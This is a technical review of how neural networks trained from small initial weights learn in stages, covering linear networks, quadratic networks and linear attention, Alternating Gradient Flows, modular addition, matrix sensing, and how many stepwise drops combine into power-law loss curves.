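
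Their main simulation had 500 inputs, 500 outputs, 375 hidden units and 275 nonzero singular values. They repeated it ten times for each of several values of ρ. As ρ shrank, the alignment curves converged on the predicted curve when plotted against ordinary time, and the loss curves did the same when plotted against t/ln(1/ρ). In smaller networks with 24 and 96 inputs, the loss against rescaled time approached a staircase with one drop for each singular value. They used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ to show the moving threshold clearly, which gives individual weights of around 10⁻²¹, far below any practical initialisation. The two phases overlap more in the runs with larger ρ.

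The time that alignment takes does not depend on ρ, but it can still be long. The singular vectors of the map align at a rate set by the gaps between its singular values. The squared error in the subspace spanned by the top k singular vectors shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2(s_k − s_{k+1})t). When Martin and colleagues left a gap of 0.2 between s_k and s_{k+1}, the error fell exponentially. When singular values crowd together on both sides of the cut-off, leaving no gap, the guaranteed rate weakens to 1/t.

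### Two meanings of alignment

In the theorem on directions, alignment means that one direction dominates the weights of every unit. For the same linear system, Martin and colleagues use the word to mean that each singular vector of the overall map, including those with tiny singular values, points along its counterpart in the data.

Suppose there are three inputs, two outputs and two hidden units, the singular values are 3 and 1, ρ = 10⁻¹², and the random start misses equal parts of the three input patterns. At time 3, the map's two singular values are about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The input pattern of the larger one is within 0.1 degrees of r_1, and that of the smaller one is within 6 degrees of r_2. Both directions have therefore nearly aligned in Martin and colleagues' sense. The strong direction also dominates in the other sense, because it is about 200,000 times stronger in the map.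 The loss has fallen by only about 0.001%, and the two directions emerge later, at times of about 4.6 and 13.8.

The two results also give the same remaining error. The leading singular vector's tilt towards the second direction shrinks like exp(−(s_1 − s_2)t). At the escape time ln(1/ε)/s_1, this equals ε^(1 − s_2/s_1), as in the theorem. With singular values 1 and 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the tilt is then still around 22 degrees. The smaller the gaps between singular values, the smaller the initial weights must be for silent alignment to finish before learning starts.

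Σ_xx drops out of the linear system, so Martin and colleagues expect early alignment for non-white inputs too. Their proofs cover only white inputs, because the exact solution requires them.

### Alignment in deeper networks

With more than two weight matrices, the early equations are no longer linear, and the two phases are less clearly separated. In simulations of deeper networks with one output, Atanasov and colleagues found that alignment still came before growth but did not happen on a separate timescale. There is no rigorous account of the order of events.

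Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated exactly how this alignment begins in an infinitely wide linear network with one output. They started from random weights of ordinary size, scaled so that the output begins near zero, and took a single gradient step. They then compared how similar each pair of training inputs was in each hidden layer before and after the step. The step adds to these similarities a rank-one term built from the correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs. In layer ℓ, the term's size is proportional to η² ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, where η is the learning rate, so it is 5 times as large in the second hidden layer as in the first, and 14 times as large in the third.

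Such features do not automatically improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin fitted a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to the features of a single layer. The step multiplied the regression's predictions by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage from the penalty but also amplifies noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no choice of step size and penalty beats a well-tuned regression on the original features. The step helps when the inputs vary strongly along one direction that also predicts the output. If there are a fifth as many examples as input coordinates and the variation along that direction is very strong, an improvement is guaranteed once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds about 0.06.

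Alignment that doesn't show up in the loss also causes a practical problem. Martin and colleagues warn that choosing a learning rate or schedule by watching the loss may disturb the alignment phase.

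## Quadratic networks and attention, where units separate, 1995 to 2026

In a linear network that starts from small random weights, every hidden unit contributes to every direction, so the units never have to specialise. Most nonlinear networks can fit their task only if different units learn different things. Physicists noticed in the 1990s that such units behave alike at first and specialise later. David Saad and Sara Solla (1995) derived equations for a two-layer network, the student, that learns to copy another network, the teacher. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Worschech and Rosenow (2024) describe how, when both networks have the same number of hidden units, the error usually drops quickly, stays on a plateau, and then falls exponentially to zero. On the plateau, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units about equally.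 The plateau ends when each student unit begins to imitate one particular teacher unit.

Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that copying a unit of a narrow network gives a stationary point of a wider one, which helps explain the plateau. A student whose units are all identical can do little more than a student with a single unit, and gradient flow keeps identical units identical. Small random differences must grow before the units can separate.

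### How long units stay alike

In Saad and Solla's model, the outgoing weights are fixed and only the incoming weights learn. Biehl, Riegler and Wöhler (1996) estimated how long the plateau lasts, and Worschech and Rosenow adapted their formula:

plateau length ≈ τ_esc (D + ln(√N/ε))

Here N is the number of inputs, D is a constant of order one, and time is the number of training examples divided by N. Differences between the units grow by a factor of e in each period τ_esc. At the start, the overlaps between student and teacher units differ by about ε/√N, so the logarithm contains √N/ε. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore adds only 2.3 τ_esc to the plateau.

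The data affect the plateau mainly through τ_esc. Yoshida and Okada (2019) extended the equations to correlated inputs and solved them numerically when Σ_xx had up to two distinct eigenvalues. Worschech and Rosenow allowed any number of distinct eigenvalues, falling off as a power law. If the average eigenvalue is 1 and the teacher's M units do not overlap, their result becomes

τ_esc = (π/2η) √(2M − 1) (2M + 1)^(3/2) / (average of λ²)

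When all inputs vary equally, the average of λ² is 1. With ten distinct eigenvalues in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/100, the average is 4.5, so the units separate 4.5 times as fast. Increasing the number of units from two to four makes τ_esc 3.7 times as long. For many units and many distinct eigenvalues, τ_esc scales as M² divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of distinct eigenvalues.

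In a simulation with 1,024 inputs and two hidden units, the plateau shortened and eventually disappeared as Worschech and Rosenow added distinct eigenvalues, but the final approach to zero error became slower. The length of the plateau can also vary between random teachers, even with very many inputs, unless all the eigenvalues are equal.

### One unit runs away

The initial weights matter much more when both layers learn from small weights and the output depends quadratically on the incoming ones. Zhang and colleagues analysed networks of the form

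f(x) = Σ_i h_i g_iᵀ Z(x) g_i

where g_i holds the incoming weights of unit i, h_i is its single outgoing weight, and Z(x) is a matrix computed from the input. If Z(x) is x xᵀ, each unit squares its weighted sum, which gives the quadratic network.

While all weights are tiny, the data enter only through the matrix Σ_yZ, the average of the correct output times Z(x). If this matrix is symmetric, the equations near zero are

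dh_i/dt = g_iᵀ Σ_yZ g_i, dg_i/dt = 2 h_i Σ_yZ g_i

Each unit evolves independently, so the index i can be left out for now. Let r_k and s_k stand for the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ_yZ, some of which may be negative, and let a_k = r_k·g be the incoming weight along r_k. Then

dh/dt = Σ_k s_k a_k², da_k/dt = 2 s_k h a_k

The quantity h² − ½ Σ_k a_k² stays constant, because both of its terms change at the rate 2h Σ_k s_k a_k². It corresponds to the conserved difference between layers in a linear network.

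A second relation ties the directions together. Each a_k grows at the relative rate 2 s_k h, and only s_k differs between directions. If the weight along direction m has grown by a factor π, the weight along direction k has grown by π^(s_k/s_m). Together with the conserved quantity, this gives the outgoing weight in terms of π alone:

h² = h(0)² + ½ Σ_k a_k(0)² (π^(2 s_k/s_m) − 1)

A single variable π now determines all the weights of the unit, and it obeys dπ/dt = 2 s_m h π. The natural choice for m is the direction that grows fastest, which has the largest positive eigenvalue if h is positive and the most negative one if h is negative.

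Once π is large, h is close to π |a_m(0)|/√2, so π grows in proportion to its own square. This is the quadratic growth law, and in the approximate equations it takes the weights to infinity at a finite time

t = (1/(2|s_m|)) ∫ dπ / (π √(h(0)² + ½ Σ_k a_k(0)² (π^(2 s_k/s_m) − 1))), with π running from 1 to infinity

In the real network, growth stops shortly before this time, when the weights reach ordinary size. The starting weights under the square root are all of order ε, so the escape time is of order 1/(|s_m| ε).

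The units start from different random weights, so they escape at different times. Shortly before its escape time, a unit's size is roughly 1/(|s_m| × time left). When the first unit reaches order one, a typical other unit is still a time of order 1/(|s_m| ε) from escaping, so its size is of order ε.

### How firm the estimate is

The last step is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zhang and colleagues argue that random starting weights differ by factors of order one, so the gaps between escape times are about as long as the escape times themselves. They do not calculate the constants, which depend on the number of units. They state this result as a proposition and the corresponding result for linear networks as a theorem.

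Their one-variable equation also assumes that h keeps its initial sign, which is not always true. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, the incoming weights along their eigenvectors are 0.02 and 0.005, and the outgoing weight h starts at −0.005. Then h turns positive after about 15 units of time, and the unit grows along the first eigenvector instead of the second. The estimate still holds, because the conserved quantity keeps the weights at order ε when h passes through zero.

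The proposition requires Σ_yZ to have both positive and negative eigenvalues, so that a unit can grow whatever the sign of its outgoing weight. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the incoming weights of a unit with a sufficiently negative outgoing weight shrink, and the unit never grows.

Staged learning can also occur without negative eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues trained a quadratic network with ten hidden units to compute x_1² + x_2² for two independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. The matrix Σ_yZ is 4 times the identity, so neither direction has a stronger signal in the data. A linear network with two equal singular values learns both directions at once. The quadratic network instead had one large unit during the intermediate plateau and two at the end, with the others close to zero.

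The first unit to escape keeps the direction it started with, because both eigenvalues are equal. Its best fit is 4/3 times the square of the input along that direction, which lowers the loss (half the average squared error) from 4 to 1.33. Recomputing Σ_yZ with the remaining error gives 0 along the learned direction and 8/3 along the perpendicular one. The loss then stalls at 1.33 because the next unit has to grow along the perpendicular direction from weights that are still tiny.

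Zhang and colleagues conjecture that units separate more strongly when the output depends on a higher power of the incoming weights. For units that cube the weighted sum of their inputs, four weights multiply and growth follows dw/dt = s w³. With s = 1, when a weight that starts at 0.010 reaches 1, one that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.013, compared with 0.038 under the quadratic law. Their simulation of a cubic network fits the conjecture.

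### Attention heads as units

Attention is the part of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, that moves information between positions in a sequence. In each attention head, the key and query weights produce a score for how much each position contributes to another, and the value weights determine what that position passes on. Standard attention converts these scores into positive proportions with the softmax function. Linear attention uses the scores directly, which makes it easier to analyse.

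A common test task is in-context regression. A prompt contains N examples, each made of an input x_n and an output y_n = β·x_n, followed by a question x_q without its answer. The vector β is new in every prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples. For suitable initial weights, a linear attention head with key vector b, query vector c and value weight h contributes

h (b · Σ_n y_n x_n) (c · x_q)

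to the answer. This is a product of three small weights. To put it in the form of the quadratic network, stack b and c into one vector g. The contribution then equals h gᵀ Z g, where Z has half of (Σ_n y_n x_n) x_qᵀ in its upper right block, the transpose of that in its lower left block, and zeros elsewhere.

If the entries of β are independent with variance 1, the average of the correct answer times (Σ_n y_n x_n) x_qᵀ is N Σ_xx². The eigenvalues of Σ_yZ therefore come in pairs, +Nλ_k²/2 and −Nλ_k²/2, so the proposition's sign condition holds automatically and each head can grow whether its value weight is positive or negative.

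The comparison with standard attention is imperfect because a softmax head whose keys and queries are close to zero still averages over all positions, so its output does not vanish when those weights do. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) strengthens the comparison for in-context regression by relating the training of a softmax layer on long prompts to that of a linear layer on an infinitely long prompt.

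Other weights in the same model can follow a different law. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses an attention model in which all weights start at order ε. Two of the weight matrices settle into a rank-one structure within a time of order ln(1/ε). The key and query weights stay at order ε during this time, because the expansion of their gradient around the origin has no term linear in the weights.

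Certain initial weights can also remove the competition between heads. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the key and query matrices of a linear attention model both start as the same small multiple of the identity. Their eigenvectors then stay fixed, and training changes only how strongly the model scales each of the data's principal directions. These scales start equal and evolve separately, much like those in a linear network with aligned initial weights.

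### Width and data in linear networks and attention

If initial differences between units cause the plateaus, adding units should shorten the plateaus, because more random draws produce a larger maximum and smaller gaps between the largest values. The scalar law dw/dt = w² roughly estimates the size of the effect. The table uses typical values for the largest two of many random weights with ε = 0.01, and ignores how what the first unit learns changes the task for the second.

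| Number of units | Largest two starting weights | Times at which they reach 1 | Size of the second when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0169 and 0.0134 | 58 and 74 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0258 and 0.0233 | 38 and 42 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.0329 and 0.0309 | 29 and 31 | 0.34 |

With 1,000 units, the runner-up is already a third of the way when the first unit arrives, so they hardly separate. The proposition still holds in the limit of small weights. With 100 units and ε = 0.0001, the runner-up is at only 0.0024, but that is 24 times ε, so the constant in "order ε" can be large in a wide layer.

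Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on both linear networks and linear attention, using the width and power-law experiments described earlier. For attention, the positive eigenvalues of Σ_yZ followed the power law. In the runs with different exponents, the linear network had 100 hidden units and the attention model had 25 heads.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
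| More units or heads | Little effect on the loss curve | Shorter plateaus |
| Smaller gaps between singular values | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Three equal singular values | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus are shorter but remain |

Both differences fit the theory. Earlier work on linear attention had found staged learning even when the eigenvalues that seemed to control the plateaus were equal, but could not explain it. This happens because a rank-one head can learn only one direction, and the other heads are still small when it finishes.

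Zhang and colleagues illustrated staged learning with 50 units in linear and ReLU networks but only ten in the quadratic network and in linear attention, because a wider layer made the plateaus very short. They also see a practical advantage in this effect, since adding heads makes linear attention learn faster while adding hidden units barely helps a linear network. The advantage depends on drawing every weight from the same distribution at every width, and shrinking the initial weights as the layer widens would counteract this speedup.

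### What the data still decide

The proposition concerns which unit escapes first. The data still affect what that unit learns. Inside a single unit, the weight along direction k grows by π^(s_k/s_m) while the weight along the leading direction grows by π. If all weights start at order ε and the leading one reaches order one, the others are of order

ε^(1 − s_k/s_m)

This is the same expression as for the directions of a linear network. Directions within a unit effectively compete under the linear growth law, with time running faster as h grows, while the units compete with each other under the quadratic law.

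A wide gap between the top two eigenvalues therefore turns the winning unit almost completely towards the leading eigenvector, while a narrow gap leaves it with a mixture of eigenvectors that later training has to separate. If the two eigenvalues are equal, as in the example with x_1² + x_2², the unit's random starting direction determines which way it turns.

When the eigenvalues are well separated, the random initial weights determine which unit grows and when, and the data determine which direction it learns. For in-context regression, the leading direction is the one along which the inputs vary most. The growth rate is proportional to the square of the variance, so a direction with half the variance grows at a quarter of the rate.

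### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turned this picture into an algorithm that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in the loss. The algorithm applies to two-layer networks with small initial weights whose hidden units output zero when their weighted sum is zero. It divides the units into dormant ones, whose weights are near zero, and active ones, which determine the network's output.

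The central quantity is a dormant unit's utility U. It is the average product of the unit's output, computed with its weights scaled to length one, and the error that the active units leave. A unit with a high utility points in a direction that would help reduce the loss. If κ small weights multiply each other in the unit's output, its size grows as

d(size)/dt = κ U size^(κ−1)

while its direction turns uphill in U at a speed proportional to size^(κ−2). With κ = 2 this is the linear growth law, and with κ = 3 the quadratic one. Training then alternates between two steps:

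1. *Utility maximisation.* Each dormant unit turns towards higher utility independently of the others, and the algorithm adds up κU over time for each. A unit of initial size w becomes active when its total reaches ln(1/w) for κ = 2, or 1/w − 1 for κ = 3. The loss stays flat during this step.
2. *Cost minimisation.* The active units, including the new one, together minimise the loss while the dormant ones wait. The loss drops, and the remaining error defines new utilities for the dormant units.

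The two steps repeat until no dormant unit remains or the loss has reached a local minimum. A unit can become dormant again if the second step moves its weights back to the origin. The growth law determines how the threshold depends on a unit's initial size. Halving that size adds 0.7 to the threshold when κ = 2, but roughly doubles it when κ = 3.

Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit of vanishing initial weights for diagonal linear networks, but the general case is unproven. Pesme and Flammarion had already found the sequence of saddles for these networks. Kunin and colleagues' explicit formulas for networks with κ = 3 assume that a dormant unit turns to its best direction instantly. Relative to its size, the unit grows about as fast as it turns, so it stays dormant longer than the formulas give. They therefore present the times from the formulas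 as lower bounds and run the algorithm numerically to get accurate ones.

For linear attention trained on in-context regression, the algorithm predicts that heads learn the principal components of the inputs one at a time, starting with the largest variance. With 32 examples per prompt and input variances of 2 and 1, the predicted loss starts at 1.5, falls to 0.57 after a head learns the first component, and falls to 0.13 after the second. It does not reach zero, because a single layer of linear attention cannot solve the regression exactly from a finite prompt.

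Linear networks need a different treatment, because rotating the hidden layer leaves their output unchanged, so individual units have no special role. Kunin and colleagues therefore apply the two steps to directions instead of units, and recover the greedy low-rank algorithm of Li, Luo and Lyu. They conjecture that after stage k the network always computes the best fit of rank k, and their simulations with unequal input variances agree closely with this.

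The conjecture can't hold for all data, though. In the earlier example with unequal input variances and a single hidden unit, the network first learns a direction that the best rank-one fit leaves out.

### Modular addition, one frequency at a time

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 20 hours, 13 + 11 = 4. Researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks have used this task for years and have repeatedly found that the networks represent numbers as waves around the clock face. Kunin and colleagues used their algorithm to explain how these waves arise and in what order.

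The input for the number a is a fixed template of p values, shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives the shifted templates for a and b and has to produce the template shifted by a + b. Each hidden unit adds a weighted sum of the first input to a weighted sum of the second, squares the result, and multiplies it by a vector of outgoing weights. Both layers learn, so each term of the output contains a product of three learned weights, and κ = 3.

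Any template is a sum of waves with different frequencies, and the size X_f of its Fourier coefficient measures how much of frequency f it contains. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant unit has the highest utility when its incoming and outgoing weight vectors are all waves of the frequency with the largest X_f. The utility has no other local maxima, so almost every dormant unit turns towards that frequency. The highest utility is proportional to X_f³, and learning the frequency lowers the loss by X_f²/p. The utility then has the same form without the learned frequency, and the remaining units turn towards the frequency with the next largest X_f.

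In the main experiment, p was 20 and the template contained three waves, with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The highest utilities are therefore in the ratio 64 : 8 : 1, and the predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. A network with 18 hidden units learned the frequencies in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest. The algorithm, run from the same initial weights, closely tracked the growth of each wave in the network's output.

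A single unit cannot learn a frequency properly, because squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the square of each input as well as the product that the task needs. Several units with the same frequency but different phases are needed to cancel the squares, and six are enough. The analysis assumes that such a group becomes active all at once, but the algorithm activates one unit per round.

Most earlier experiments used a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its Fourier coefficients are all equally large, so the formula does not order the frequencies, and the random initial weights have to determine the order.

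### From clocks to groups

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to other operations and longer inputs. A group is a set of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network receives a sequence of n operations and must output their combined effect. Modular addition of two numbers is the case where the operations are rotations of a polygon and n = 2. In some groups the order matters, because rotating a triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first.

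For a general group, irreducible representations take the place of waves. A representation writes every operation as a matrix, so that combining operations becomes multiplying matrices, and it is irreducible if the matrices don't split into smaller blocks. The template again has a coefficient for each representation, which is now a matrix. Let X be the largest factor by which that matrix stretches a vector, and d the dimension of the representation. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with suitable units learns the representations one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest

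X^(n+1) / (C d)^((n−1)/2)

where C is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. Longer sequences make the network more sensitive to the template's coefficients, and they also favour representations of low dimension. If X is the same for all of them, a real one-dimensional representation beats a real two-dimensional one by a factor of 1.4 when n = 2, and by a factor of 16 when n = 9. Marchetti and colleagues suggest this is why researchers who had looked for such an order in experiments with pairs found it hard to detect.

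The data matter more in the theorem than under ordinary gradient descent. The theorem gives each unit its own learning rate, which is larger for smaller units and exactly cancels the extra factors of size in the growth law. Every unit then grows exponentially at a rate set by its utility, and its initial size affects its escape time only logarithmically. Under plain gradient flow, escape time depends directly on both initial size and utility, so a unit that starts larger can make up for a lower utility. The analysis also assumes that newly active units stay aligned with their representation while they minimise the loss, which Marchetti and colleagues observe in practice but do not prove.

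The cancellation problem gets much worse for longer sequences, because isolating the product of n inputs takes up to 2ⁿ hidden units. For addition modulo 20, Marchetti and colleagues' construction uses 60 hidden units for two numbers and 960 for five. They trained 2,205 networks, varying the width, modulus and sequence length, and the width at which training succeeded scaled as predicted.

Deeper and recurrent networks can avoid the problem by combining the operations two at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct such solutions but do not show that gradient descent finds them. The recurrent networks they trained did learn the representations one at a time.

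### Features spread over units or held by a few

Linear and quadratic networks can have nearly identical loss curves and still store what they learn differently. In a linear network, every unit carries part of every feature, so removing one unit out of 100 typically weakens each feature by about 1%. In the quadratic network that learned x_1² + x_2², two of the ten units each hold one feature. Removing either of them destroys its feature, while removing any of the other eight changes almost nothing.

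In the 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish separation caused by the data, which leads to low-rank weights, from separation caused by the initial weights, which leads to sparse weights, where most units stay near zero. They point out that sparse networks are easier to prune, meaning that engineers can delete units with little retraining. Researchers who study what networks have learned should also find features more easily when they sit in single units.

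Modular addition lies between these two cases. Each unit serves one frequency, but each frequency requires a group of units whose by-products cancel. Deleting one unit therefore damages one feature and leaves the others intact.

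## Quadratic networks with fixed output weights and power-law loss curves, from 2021

Units separate in a quadratic network because its output multiplies three learned weights: the outgoing weight and the incoming weight counted twice. Many theoretical papers simplify the network by holding every outgoing weight at 1 and training only the incoming ones. The output then contains just two learned factors, and this changes the growth law. When both layers learn, the incoming weights near zero follow dg_i/dt = 2 h_i Σ_yZ g_i, and h_i changes as well. When every h_i stays at 1, this reduces to

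dg_i/dt = 2 Σ_yZ g_i

This equation is linear in the weights. The component of g_i along the eigenvector r_k grows as exp(2 s_k t), at the same rate in every unit, so units keep their relative sizes. By the time the leading direction reaches ordinary size, the others have size ε^(1 − s_k/s_1), as in a linear network. So "quadratic network" can mean either of two quite different things:

| | Both layers learn | Outgoing weights fixed at 1 |
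|---|---|---|
| Growth near zero | Quadratic law | Linear law |
| Escape time | Of order 1/ε | Of order ln(1/ε) |
| What separates | Units | Directions |
| Learning x_1² + x_2² with ten units | One square after the other | Both squares together |

Fixing the outgoing weights also limits the network to computing sums of squares. These are never negative, so the weights along any eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue shrink instead of growing.

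In 2019, Gissin and colleagues solved a version of this case in which the network has as many hidden units as inputs and its initial weights are perpendicular and equal in size. They proved that the strength of each direction follows du/dt = u(s − u), the sigmoid law of two-layer linear networks in a different unit of time. The link to matrix sensing explains why they had to replace the squared error with the variance of the error to get this result.

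### The same problem as matrix sensing

With outgoing weights of 1, the network's output is

Σ_i (g_i·x)² = xᵀ A x, where A = Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

The output is a weighted sum of the entries of A, so each training example gives one weighted sum of the entries of the matrix the network has to find. Recovering an unknown matrix from such sums is called matrix sensing, and matrix completion is a special case of it.

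In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) wrote a d × d matrix as UUᵀ, where U is also d × d, and ran gradient descent on U from small initial weights. If the true matrix has rank r, about d r² random measurements are enough, far fewer than the d² free entries of U. Many other matrices fit the same measurements, but gradient descent finds one close to the true matrix, and the bound on its error shrinks with the initial weights. The matrix stays close to low rank during training, and for low-rank matrices a modest number of measurements gives nearly the same loss as unlimited data. Gradient descent on the entries of the matrix itself fits the measurements but does not recover the true matrix.

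Li, Luo and Lyu compared the early growth of U to power iteration, a standard method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the vector points along the top eigenvector. For the later stages, *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, when the whole matrix is visible, a network with general small initial weights passes through the best approximation of each rank in turn.

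For a network, the measurements are not fully random, because they all have the form x xᵀ. With Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the average squared error is

2 × (sum of squared entries of A − A*) + (trace of A − trace of A*)²

where A* is the true matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. *Greedy Pruning with Group Lasso Provably Generalizes for Matrix Sensing* (2023) identifies the last term as the difference from ordinary matrix sensing. It depends only on the total size of the weights, so early in training it makes them grow equally in every direction. If the target is a sum of r squares along perpendicular directions, Σ_yZ has eigenvalue r + 2 along those directions and r along all others. With two squares the useful directions grow twice as fast as the useless ones, but with 20 squares they grow only 10% faster.

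Subtracting each unit's average output removes the trace term and leaves eigenvalues of 2 and 0. Measuring the variance of the error, as Gissin and colleagues did, has the same effect. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a trainable bias or a normalisation layer after the squaring also does this.

### Random starts in many dimensions

So far, ε has been the size of the initial weights. In a network with many inputs, learning can start slowly even if those weights aren't small. If a unit's incoming weights form a random vector of length one in d dimensions, that vector's overlap with any given target direction, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. This small overlap takes the place of the weight size as ε.

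Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how long the overlap takes to grow. A journal published their paper in 2021. They considered losses that, averaged over the data, depend only on the overlap m with a single unknown direction. Near m = 0, such a loss has the form

loss(m) ≈ loss(0) − c m^k

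where c is positive. The power k is the information exponent, the order of the first derivative of the loss that isn't zero at m = 0. The slope of the loss then gives

dm/dt proportional to m^(k−1)

The growth law dm/dt = m^(k−1) is linear in m for k = 2 and quadratic for k = 3. The table gives the time m takes to grow from 1/√d to 1 under this law, and the number of training examples that Ben Arous and colleagues found necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

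| Information exponent k | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | d |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | d |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 | d² |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 | d³ |

The number of examples grows faster than the time because of noise. Online stochastic gradient descent uses one new example per step, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. After T steps of size δ/d, the random errors in the overlap add up to about δ√T/d. To keep them below the initial overlap of 1/√d, δ can be at most √(d/T). Without noise, the overlap needs about (d/δ) × d^((k−2)/2) steps when k is at least 3. Substituting the largest allowed δ gives T = d^(k−1).

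When a network has to learn a function of one weighted sum z of Gaussian inputs, the function's information exponent is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial it correlates with, starting from z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. ReLU and z³ have exponent 1, and z² has exponent 2. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes its correlation with z and raises the exponent to 3.

In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath used 300,000 examples to learn the square and 90 million to learn z³ − 3z. When training started from an overlap of 0.5 instead of a random one, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for either function. For any exponent, the final descent takes a number of examples proportional to d, so for exponents of 2 or more the initial search uses nearly all the data. For odd exponents, the theorem also assumes that the initial overlap is positive, since a negative one shrinks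 towards zero.

### Targets with several hidden directions

The information exponent describes a target with one hidden direction. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to targets that depend on several of the d input coordinates. When each coordinate is 1 or −1, any target is a sum of products of coordinates. The leap complexity is the largest number of new coordinates that any product adds when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible.

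The product z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4 has leap 4, because the network has to find all four coordinates at once. Adding the shorter products z_1, z_1 z_2 and z_1 z_2 z_3 lowers the leap to 1. Once the network has learned z_1, the term z_1 z_2 gives it a strong signal for z_2, and it then learns z_3 and z_4 in the same way. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online training takes about d^(leap−1) steps, or d steps if the leap is 1. For a single Hermite polynomial of one Gaussian coordinate, the leap equals the information exponent.

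Their main simulation had d = 100 inputs and a target made of four products, which added 1, 4, 4 and 5 new coordinates in turn. The loss fell in four drops, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ training steps. Abbe and colleagues proved the conjecture for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs, using two-layer networks that learn one layer at a time with modified gradient steps. Their proof that training moves from saddle to saddle covers targets whose leaps grow during training, and they leave open whether the same holds when leaps can shrink. They also expect that reusing examples would reduce the number of examples needed to about d^(leap/2).

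### From sharp steps to a smooth curve

A target with few hidden directions produces a loss curve with visible steps. The loss of large language models instead falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the amount of data or training time. One proposed explanation is that a large model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at very different times.

A small calculation with sigmoids shows how this could work. Suppose direction j has target strength 1/j, starts at a millionth of that strength, and follows the two-layer sigmoid law. It then reaches half its target strength at time 6.9 × j. The table measures time in units of 6.9. The loss is the sum of the squared remaining errors over infinitely many directions, and it starts at 1.64.

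| Time | Directions at least half learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.093 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.023 |

Early in training, the loss falls in visible steps. It halves between times 0.9 and 1.2, then falls by less than 3% between 1.2 and 1.5. Later steps are smaller and overlap, and from time 2.5 onwards the loss falls as a power law, proportional to 1/t, although every direction still follows its own sigmoid.

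The same reasoning works for other spectra. If direction j has strength j^(−α), it emerges at a time proportional to j^α, so by time t the network has learned about t^(1/α) directions. The sum of j^(−2α) over the remaining directions is proportional to n^(1−2α), where n is the number already learned. Substituting n = t^(1/α) gives

loss proportional to t^(−(2α−1)/α)

This requires α above 1/2, because otherwise the sum diverges. The loss falls as 1/t when α = 1 and as t^(−2/3) when α = 0.75.

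### The theorem for quadratic networks

The calculation assumes that the directions evolve separately. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* that the result also holds from random initial weights. Their target is a weighted sum of r squares along perpendicular directions, with weights c_j = j^(−α), where r may grow with d, but more slowly. The network has fixed, equal outgoing weights and subtracts each unit's average output. Its inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

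Under gradient flow, the network's alignment with direction j jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 at a time proportional to ln(d)/c_j. This is the time that exponential growth from 1/√d takes. For α above 1/2, the loss is of order

t^(−(2α−1)/α) + (number of hidden units)^(−(2α−1))

where t measures time in units of ln d. The second term is what remains when the network runs out of units. For α below 1/2, the weak directions together hold most of the loss. The network then needs a number of units proportional to r, and training takes of order r ln d. At α = 0 all the directions emerge together, and the loss falls in a single sharp drop.

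The proof is difficult because random initial weights mix the directions. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues used the fact that the matrix of alignments obeys a Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation in which a solution that starts from a larger matrix stays larger at all times. They bounded the random starting matrix between two diagonal ones, for which the directions evolve separately, and showed that both bounds converge to the same curve as d grows. In one of their examples, the alignment with the weaker of two directions didn't rise monotonically.

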